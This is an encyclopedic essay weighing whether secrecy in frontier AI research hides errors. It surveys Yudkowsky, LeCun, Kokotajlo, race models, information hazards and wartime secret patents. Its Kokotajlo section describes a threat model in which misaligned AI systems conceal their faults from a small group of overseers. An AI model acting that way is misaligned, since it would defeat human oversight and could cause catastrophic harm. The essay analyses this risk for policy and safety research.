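# Does Secrecy in AI Research Hide Mistakes? Closed Research, Error Correction and the Hazards of Publishing

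## Research closure and the claim that it hides mistakes

Research closure is an organisation's ability and decision to keep ideas, code and results within a chosen group. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term comes up in debates over how a company or government should build very powerful systems. Some people who fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe think a responsible project must keep its research closed, because less careful rivals would otherwise use its results without its precautions. Advocates of open science reply that a closed project also shuts out the people who would have caught its mistakes. Optimists about AI risk often agree, as do some people who fear catastrophe, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who argued against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

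The dispute is about error correction, which means finding, reporting and fixing mistakes in a system, a method or a claim. All sides support it, but they disagree about who has to see the work for it to happen and what harm could come from letting them see it.

Research can also be closed within a company through siloing, where staff see only what their own work requires. Operational security ("opsec") means protecting secrets from theft, which is separate from deciding to keep them. A company can decide who should have its model and still lack the means to enforce that decision. Wai Chee Dimock recounts in Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* that someone leaked Meta's Llama model onto the message board 4chan within days of its release under a non-commercial licence.

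### What a developer can close, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It holds several kinds of material and can release or withhold each one separately:

- model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model and retrain it;
- training methods, including the algorithms, the choice of data and the engineering lessons;
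- capability results, which show what a system can do and which changes improved it;
- evaluation results, from tests of the model's behaviour and of any dangerous abilities;
- incidents, the records of what went wrong in training or in use;
- safety methods, the techniques for detecting or preventing failures.

Basdevant and François, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, likewise treat openness component by component. Two more terms can apply to any item on the list. A capability advance is a method or result that makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. A safety finding is a result about how AI systems fail, or how to detect or prevent those failures. It may come from an incident, an evaluation or a safety team's own experiments.

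A company that withholds its incident records hides evidence of past errors, and one that withholds its weights denies outsiders their best means of looking for new ones. Releasing weights and training methods also helps hostile actors a great deal. Most incident reports help them very little, though a report that explains how someone defeated a safeguard is an exception.

It also matters who is excluded. A developer may withhold research from colleagues on other teams, rival companies, expert reviewers, regulators or the public, and it can keep work from rivals while still showing it to reviewers. In an embedded assessment, for example, outsiders work inside a company with access to its staff, systems and documents. The company may insist on redacting their report, which means removing information before others may read it. This keeps capability advances from competitors while still letting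 outsiders check the work. Closed research can therefore be reviewed, though a company that wants to keep its research closed can easily end up leaving it unreviewed as well.

### Yudkowsky's standard

The most explicit case for closure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that later ran its own closed research programme. In November 2017 he answered a researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A colleague published his answer five years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Operational adequacy is his term for meeting the organisational standards a project would need to build powerful AI safely. The six dimensions are trustworthy command,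 research closure, strong opsec, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and enough resources to compete. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

Yudkowsky grades closure at three levels. At the token level, everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and certain ideas from outsiders. Staff can get away with not publishing, at moderate personal sacrifice, but somebody always objects that another group will publish the same idea in six months. At the improving level, some staff understand why secrecy is necessary and have formed a closed silo with the leadership's approval. A project is adequate only when everyone on it understands and agrees with closure, and when it withholds information from anyone who does not need it. If an adequate project joins an improving one, it becomes a silo inside an open organisation,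 which he counts as inadequate.

His first reason is that publishing insights gives away the lead a careful project needs. Alignment limits how a project can design its system, and more transparent designs are often less powerful, so a careful project moves more slowly than a careless one. He asks for a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors, and two years in his stricter grading of resources.

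He also expected a dangerous period of at least a year when a project would have an AGI but could not yet align it well enough to do even one limited task that would stop others from destroying the world. Anyone who obtained the code during that period could remove the safeguards, sacrifice transparency for power and run the system at full strength. If several governments' spies obtained it, each government would fear the others, and at least one would probably get the argument about alignment wrong.

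Yudkowsky guessed that if the key ideas and architectural lessons leaked from a project on course to build an alignable AGI, even without the code, others could build an unsafe AGI sooner and with a tenth of the labour.

That figure is a guess with no calculation behind it, and it has aged worse than the rest. Scott Alexander, who objected to OpenAI's early plans for openness, wrote in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the objectors had "assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak". They did not yet know how much would depend on computing power and training. A tenth of the labour is a smaller saving when the rival must still pay for the hardware. The worry about stripped safeguards has held up better, because, as Alexander notes, anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Alexander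 also puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, half of the shortest lead that Yudkowsky asked for. (The comparison is loose. Yudkowsky cared about the gap between careful and careless projects, and some careless projects may be closed.)

Yudkowsky relies on insiders to catch a closed project's mistakes. In his view, an adequate project writes down the assumptions its alignment depends on and monitors whether they are true, and a technical lead with nearly unlimited authority notices deep problems before they cause a failure. He does not mention outside review in any of his grades of closure. He would probably doubt its value, since he thinks people with only ordinary caution cannot tell deep safety work from empty statements. But the same doubt applies to the executives who must choose the technical lead.

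Siloing also makes it harder for staff to find mistakes in other teams' work. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader proposed testing confidentiality by offering a staff member a bonus for extracting secrets from another section. The test would succeed if that section reported the suspicious questions. An engineer who suspects a mistake in another team's work would have to ask much the same questions, and could be reported for asking them.

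### Three claims to test

"Secrecy hides mistakes" is too loose to check against evidence. It contains three claims:

1. Closure hides errors from people able to catch them. If so, outsiders who gain access should find faults that insiders had missed, and errors should last longer in closed work than in comparable open work.
2. Closure weakens peer review, the criticism of research by independent experts, and whistleblowing, the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by insiders. If so, closed organisations should submit fewer of their claims to independent judgement, and their staff should have trouble reporting what they know.
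3. Closure slows the spread of safety findings. If so, developers should be slow to learn of failures and remedies that a competitor already knows about.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A company might guard its weights and training methods but still publish every safety finding, or it might publish nothing but protect its whistleblowers well. In a deliberate form of the third claim, called safety hoarding, a company withholds useful safety research for commercial or reputational advantage. Concerns about dangerous rivals don't justify this, though a company could use them as an excuse.

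### Feedback loops need a further premise

Optimists about AI risk often argue from feedback loops. The AI researcher Nora Belrose used this argument in 2023 to oppose a moratorium on models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers must repeatedly judge its behaviour accurately, choose a correction and intervene. A pause would break this loop by confining researchers to models they could already align fairly well. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to study. They produced theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments, which in Belrose's judgement taught the field very little and may have misled it.

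This is an argument for testing on real systems, which a closed developer can do. Its staff have the newest model, can read and alter its internals, and can retrain it when it misbehaves. Belrose's argument that AI should be easier to align than a child or a pet depends on this access to the internals, and nobody has more of it than the developer. The need for feedback loops supports open publication only if insiders overlook or suppress errors that outsiders with the same material would find and report. That may well be true, but it is a claim about organisations, and the history of alignment research before 2020 does not settle it.

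Belrose's reasoning does apply to some kinds of closure. A company that keeps its strongest models from its own safety staff breaks the feedback loop internally. Withholding weights also puts independent alignment researchers in roughly the position Belrose feared from a pause, because they can fully inspect only weaker models. If Alexander's estimate is right, those models are about six months behind, which is a handicap but much less severe than the shortage of capable models before GPT-3.

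### The open-science position

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has publicly claimed that "if an advance is not published, it's not research ...". He recalls this claim in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, and says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories and look amazing because no one challenged or verified them. He says peer review is imperfect and can feel brutal, but it can stop this. He adds that scientists who know they must publish use better methods from the start, and that managers who cannot judge research themselves can watch how the outside world receives it.

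LeCun speaks from experience of running such a laboratory, and the mechanism he describes is believable, though he names no particular failure. It also fits some components better than others, because peer review tests the claims in a paper, and a faulty safeguard in a product or a training run that nobody monitored may never appear in one.

LeCun grants that a laboratory could raise its threshold for publishing on grounds of safety or geopolitics, but he says, "The more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down." He also calls it impossible for a small team working in secret to reach AGI within a few years, because a problem that hard needs the whole scientific community. He and Yudkowsky contradict each other on this factual question. If LeCun is right, closure destroys the lead it is meant to protect. If closed companies can stay ahead anyway, slower progress in capabilities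 would hardly trouble someone who fears AI, but slower progress in safety still would.

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, signed by more than 1,800 people including LeCun, argues that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". It concedes that people can abuse openly available models, but says the same is true of proprietary technology. It calls for independent research, tools to help regulators monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new developers. It also acknowledges that its signatories disagree about how developers should manage and release open models. The statement appeals to repeated experience but cites no case, so it is better read as a hypothesis with distinguished backers than as evidence. Neither the statement nor the interview discusses whistleblowing, which guards against a different failure, in which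 a company knows about an error and keeps quiet.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July that more than 270 organisations had signed by early August, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed although both offer mostly closed models. The letter defends the freedom to release weights but does not commit signatories to disclose their training methods, evaluations or incidents. A company can therefore support it and still withhold most of the information that bears on its own mistakes.

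Other arguments for openness have little to do with error. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. In a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, LeCun called the dangers of open AI "very widely overstated" and likened limits on access to limits on the printing press (transcribed in Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026). Someone who thinks the dangers are greater than LeCun does could accept his point about fooling oneself and still want some results kept closed.

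### The hazard on the other side

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A published capability advance can be one, because careless and hostile people can read it too. OpenAI's founders discussed this problem when the company was new. In an email that Fortune (2024) dates to 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that if AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with access to enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He thought sharing was right for the time being because it helped recruitment, but that closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". Elon Musk replied "Yup", according to emails OpenAI later published.

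Anthropic, a frontier developer, did not sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a statement in which he denies seeking a ban on open weights. The letter's signatories expect open models to strengthen defenders, but Amodei thinks biology could favour attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

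A model has to be tested before its weights are released because release is hard to undo. The Microsoft letter itself acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are public, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Outsiders may find a flaw sooner in an open model than in a closed one, but the developer cannot then repair the copies already downloaded.

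## Arguments and formal models of secrecy and error

### Why outside criticism should catch errors

The expectation that outsiders will find flaws that insiders missed is much older than AI. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Scientists should share their findings (communalism), judge a claim by its method, not by who made it (universalism), keep their own interests out of their judgements (disinterestedness) and treat every claim as open to challenge (organised scepticism). The philosopher Karl Popper explained why the scepticism matters. However many observations agree with a theory, the next one may refute it, so scientists gain confidence in a theory when it survives severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it were false.

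*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies both ideas to AI. Calling a system safe means claiming that it will not do certain things, even under untested conditions. A safety researcher therefore learns less from a benchmark score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases that failed.

The tester may not have to be an outsider. Outsiders are useful because the people who built a system tend to choose tests that share their design assumptions, and they lose something if a test fails. An outsider may have neither problem. But Merton's norm of organised scepticism requires only critics who have access and a reason to find fault, while his norm of communalism gives everyone access. A closed project could keep the first and drop the second by paying a team to attack its own claims. It is doubtful that the team would press hard enough, since both its salaries and its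 information would come from the project. Under Yudkowsky's closure standard, the team would also have to show that it needed the information.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo's argument, which AI Futures Project published in 2025, begins with a prediction that few people will oversee the first AGI. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects company leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. A company whose AI does research will also need fewer human researchers, who might reveal the secret. He predicts that the company will use AGI to build stronger systems while a few dozen people check whether those systems are aligned. In his account, a similarly small group of executives and White House officials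 will read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously, and they will invite few outside experts because each one might leak.

His next step concerns the kind of mistake they could make. Some alignment failures leave a system that lets people find and fix the problem, and others produce a system that tries to stop them from noticing. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single failure of the concealing kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few. He points out that SpaceX engineers have well-understood physics and detailed simulations, yet their rockets still blow up, after which they correct the simulations and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training process will produce. He concludes that the overseers will most likely end up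 with a superhuman system that is misaligned and that they believe to be aligned. (He puts rough probabilities on this in a footnote, but they add up to 95% and their labels do not match his own list.)

Kokotajlo also fears that the people in charge could use AGI to seize power. That is a reason for openness even if they make no technical mistakes, so it doesn't bear on whether secrecy hides errors.

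He used to oppose openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn of a secret American project whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that their systems do not endanger the public, and let their staff criticise it without vetting the criticism. He does not call for releasing weights. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also argued for sharing capability evaluations.

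Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to the problem. That is a guess about how many people would look for mistakes, and it leaves open whether they would find any. A system that can fool staff who can inspect its internals might also fool an academic who can only send it questions. His argument is strongest for mistakes that overseers could have recognised but had reasons to dismiss, such as the cost of redesigning the system to make it easier to monitor.

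In the comments under the AI Futures Project essay, one reader objected that Kokotajlo had considered the wrong rivals. The reader argued that American companies probably spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure would tell them things they did not know. It would also point them towards the right research and help them raise money, and access to the models would let them train their own systems on the outputs. The reader suggested that the real disagreement might be over how much this would speed rivals up.

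Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but not necessarily reasons against a rule that binds every company. Under such a rule, the effect on safety would depend on whether companies would spend more on it if their rivals were further behind. The commenter added that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on already, while everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype, and that monitoring and a limit of ten thousand users would contain most of the misuse.

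The objector was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would raise spending on safety, but argued that companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety seriously. If so, a disclosure rule would hurt the careful companies most. Neither side estimated the speed-up.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a project contains one serious flaw. Its internal team catches 60% of such flaws, and three independent outside teams catch 30% each. The chance that all four teams miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.7³, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 86%.

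Some flaws may be invisible to everyone, either because no existing test reveals them or because the system hides them. If a fifth of flaws are like this, the internal team's detection rate falls from 60% to 48% and the combined rate falls from 86% to 69%, so openness adds 21 percentage points.

| Outside teams | Flaws caught if all are visible | Flaws caught if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|
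| 0 | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 72% | 58% |
| 3 | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

The first few teams bring most of the benefit. With a fifth of flaws invisible, ten outside teams add 31 points, and no number of teams can add more than 32. On these figures, most of Kokotajlo's extra brainpower would go into finding the same flaws again. Probably the best reason to want a crowd is that some members might bring new methods that make invisible flaws visible, in which case a larger crowd would do better than these figures suggest.

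Against the gain stands the chance that somebody misuses what the project discloses. Openness pays if

0.21 × (harm of a missed flaw) > (added chance of misuse) × (harm of misuse).

If the two harms are equal, openness is the better choice as long as it raises the chance of misuse by less than 21 percentage points. If misuse would be ten times as bad, the limit is 2.1 points. An embedded assessment could provide much of the benefit of openness while adding far less to the risk of misuse.

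Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a frontier developer, including the internal and outside teams' detection rates, the share of invisible flaws, the added chance of misuse and the size of either harm. An internal team cannot calculate its detection rate because it cannot count the flaws it missed. The example's most generous assumption is probably that the teams detect flaws independently. If the flaws that get past the internal team are the hard ones, outsiders will catch fewer than 30% of them. The formula also assumes that the project fixes whatever anyone finds, and that rivals do not change their behaviour when they learn what the project can do.

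### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals might change their behaviour. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

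A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The resulting level of safety depends on what the teams know:

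- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, *s* stops at 1 if the formula gives more. For two teams, the chances of disaster come out as follows:

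| Enmity and capability range | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, disaster is more likely the more the teams know. When teams know only their own strength, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak, since any strong team would have won and been careful. When capabilities are public, the leader becomes reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often. The second row shows an exception. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity and the range of capability are both low, public information is safer than private information, although complete ignorance is still safest.

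This result supports some secrecy about capabilities, but it does not address the main argument for openness, which is that critics can catch mistakes. Each team in the model knows its exact chance of causing a disaster and accepts it, so it has no safety mistakes for a critic to correct. Disclosure in the model also reveals only how strong the teams are and gives nobody a better method. The safest condition requires teams not to know their own strength, which no real developer can choose because a company has at least some idea of how strong it is. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement to stop racing.

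Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. Their model has two states, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the smallest lead guarantees victory, as it does in the earlier model.

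Publishing capabilities then leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on *m*. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. At *m* = 6, a state in an even race that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. At *m* = 1, the same sacrifice raises it only to about 52%, which is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster.

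The article illustrates the model with four historical cases. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the United States, privately convinced that it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that know they are far behind have mostly declined to compete. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, started a race between two close rivals. The cases fit the model but do little to test it, because there is only one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information.

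The decisiveness of the AI race is a matter of judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and AI developers do improve successive models by methods they largely understand. But a company that comes second with one model can try again with the next, so a small lead seldom decides the race. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals already race as hard as they can, the question matters less, because news about a competitor cannot lead them to drop precautions they are not taking. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any one formal model, including their own.

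Later writers have drawn on both effects. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cites the article in warning that test results shared before a model's release could alert competitors, who might then rush. It suggests reporting only whether a model has passed a high threshold, which would tell regulators about a danger without giving rivals a detailed score. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh tends to support disclosure. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing probably also promotes secrecy, and so makes it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks.

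### Sharing the work itself

A race model in which disclosure reveals only a score omits the larger worry that rivals will copy the work. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) addresses this by separately considering openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom expected openness about code and science to make the AI race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier. That would shrink the lead that Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to have. A team might then fall behind a less careful one if it spent another six months making a finished system controllable, or if its safety methods made the system run a hundred times slower. On Scott Alexander's estimate, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead that today's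 best closed models have over open-weight ones.

He also argued that because safety researchers tend to publish anyway, a general move towards openness would speed up capability research more than safety research, leaving less time to prepare. He thought this effect was fairly weak, since he did not expect marginal increases in openness to change the overall pace much.

Bostrom also argued that open development makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems "might all contain the same control flaw". He was replying to the argument that many AI systems from many developers would keep each other in check. More people would be looking at the shared code, which should help them find flaws, but any flaw they all missed would be in every system built on it. In terms of the worked example, sharing code may increase both the number of flaws caught and the harm from a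 missed one.

Bostrom nevertheless judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also saw a benefit in making it less likely that a small group would monopolise advanced AI. Like Sutskever, he noted that openness helps recruitment, since talented researchers want to build reputations. His conclusions rest on reasoning with almost no data, and he called the analysis preliminary. Still, he was right to separate safety from capabilities, since the strongest arguments for openness concern safety findings and the strongest against it concern capability advances.

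### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The added chance of misuse in the break-even formula depends on who can use a publication and for what. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that favor misuse and those that favor defense against it.

An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have discovered its result anyway, or if they cannot understand it or afford to apply it. Publication therefore helps attackers most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use a result but not to produce it. The zone differs between the components of a single release. A new idea helps skilled groups that nearly had it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training.

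Defenders also gain little from what they already knew, and publication helps them only if a defence exists and they can put it in place at a bearable cost. Software meets this condition unusually well, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates then deliver it to every user. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and owners had no complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone design better shelters against a nuclear attack.

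Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after an argument over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision applied the rules of computer security, where disclosure often favours the defender. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy weak, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection software might help, but it could require monitoring private calls. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

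That verdict covers only deliberate misuse and omits the benefits of openness for scientific progress and public oversight. An appendix suggests extending the framework to accidents, where the balance could be different. If the danger comes from a defect in the AI system, its developers can repair it instead of asking society to adapt. Openness about accidental failures is therefore more likely to be worthwhile than openness about methods of attack. Its value still depends on whether anyone knows how to repair the defect, and current methods for aligning models are imperfect. If developers could fix only half of the flaws that outsiders found, the 21 points in the worked example would fall to about 10.

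### The unilateralist's curse

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers considering a risky publication to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain what goes wrong when everyone decides alone.

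Suppose several groups hold the same hazardous result and all want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of publishing, with some random, unbiased error. If any one of them publishes, the result is out, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them. If publishing would do one unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single group wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. With *N* independent groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four groups and 58% for five.

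The arithmetic is the same as in the detection example, where the chance that at least one of three outside teams finds a flaw is 1 − 0.7³. Adding independent people raises both the chance that somebody notices a mistake and the chance that somebody makes one that affects everyone. A reviewer who reports a flaw that isn't there wastes some time until others check the report, but a group that wrongly publishes a dangerous method cannot take it back. It therefore makes sense to let many people criticise a project but far fewer decide alone what to release.

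Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, people expect initiatives to have an average value of zero. If two people are deciding, each should publish only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Discussing the decision would also help, but the groups may be unable to do so without spreading the information they are worried about.

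The unilateralist's curse is reversed when any one person can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. This may also happen inside a company. If the legal, security and communications departments can each veto a paper, the most pessimistic department decides, and the company will withhold useful safety findings too often. The curse is therefore an argument against leaving publication to individual judgement, but it doesn't support secrecy in general.

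The model assumes independent errors, but AI laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may misjudge a hazard in the same direction. That would weaken the curse without improving their shared judgement. The model also does not establish whether a given publication is harmful. Where publishing is beneficial, having many possible publishers is an advantage, because one group's excessive caution does not stop the others from publishing.

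### Extreme transparency and its limits

Navaie makes the most demanding recent proposal for openness in safety work, which is that alignment research should "practise extreme transparency". Researchers would register their protocols in advance and release datasets, saved versions of their models and evaluation code at the outset, so that others could check the work continuously. According to Navaie, only this kind of scrutiny can give safety claims the very low risk of error they need.

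The rest of the proposal is less extreme than the phrase. Navaie allows researchers to redact a release, delay it or restrict it to vetted outsiders. A committee that includes people from outside the study would have to name the likely misuser, estimate the harm and set a date for reconsidering. It would then disclose that it had approved a restriction, and anyone could contest the decision. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and adverse event reports but keep their manufacturing routes secret. A closed developer could follow these rules without revealing its capability advances.

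*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) raises a different doubt about AI openness, which is whether anyone would use the released material. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and institutions, rather than of its separate parts. The paper distinguishes the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible and from the effects its makers want. A licence may permit anyone to modify a model when almost nobody can afford the computing power. People may also be able to do something but not do it, or do it without the intended result.

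Paris and Rismani illustrate this with a hypothetical language model for speakers of a minority dialect. Their main concern is whether such a community gains autonomy. They do not measure how often outsiders find errors, but their lessons apply fairly easily to error correction. A developer that wants scrutiny would have to ask who can check its work, what legal or financial obstacles those people face, whether they understand what they may do with the material, whether suppliers control parts of it, and who will keep checking as the system changes.

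Navaie's pilot data give the critique some support. In a sample of ten alignment papers, all available to critics, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%, and Navaie coded it alone. The method would also miss any replication published after the paper. A defender of extreme transparency could fairly answer that it hadn't been tried, since only one of the ten papers met the pilot's standard for disclosure.

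Navaie's proposal partly anticipates this problem. It would require researchers to commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, and it would reward people who find flaws. These measures probably matter more than the transparency. If each outside team in the worked example has only a one-in-three chance of doing the review, its effective detection rate falls from 30% to 10%, and the gain from three teams falls from 21 points to about 9. A single paid team that was certain to do the review, and had enough access to catch half of the visible flaws, would add 16 points, and the developer would not have to publish anything the team used.

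## Measured effects of secrecy in other fields

The worked example had to use invented detection rates, but researchers have measured the effects of secrecy in other fields. They compared what happened to results that governments or companies closed off with what happened to similar results that stayed open.

Openness might lead to more follow-on work (later research that builds on a result), help people find more of the errors in that result, or push whoever is responsible to fix those errors sooner. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for all of them, though people often argue as if it were. Researchers can repeat a mistake in a hundred later papers without noticing it, and a company can know about a flaw for years without fixing it.

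### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor who received an order could not appeal or obtain the patent, and needed permission to disclose the invention. During the war the office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25, for inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled most of the orders still in force.

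Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation as a natural experiment. A patent application filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for a few months. Gross compared each year's secret patents with that year's open patents in the same technical class, and checked whether any later patent had cited them by 1979.

The length of secrecy made no detectable difference across the whole sample, but it did among inventors who had no research contract with the government's wartime science office. About 86% of that group's patents were eventually cited. Relative to open patents from the same years, the group's secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy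 prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the originals permanently.

Contractors' patents showed no such loss. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. Either fact could explain the result, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. If the permission explains it, then sharing within a vetted group preserves much of the follow-on work, which would support the case for closed research with outside reviewers.

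Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Gross compared patenting before and after the war among firms that had received at least one secrecy order. After allowing for pre-war records, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The decline was largest among small firms, and contractors showed no clear change. Products based on secret patents were also delayed. Almost none of the new chemical terms from these patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of DuPont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, but by 1949 the difference from other patents had disappeared.

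The main weakness is that a secrecy order withheld the patent as well as the information. A firm may have left a field because it lost its monopoly, and would have left even if the invention had been public. Selection is a smaller problem. Officials chose important inventions, so Gross compares early orders with late ones, which works only if the officials' standards stayed the same. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. If this rise reflects looser standards, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate.

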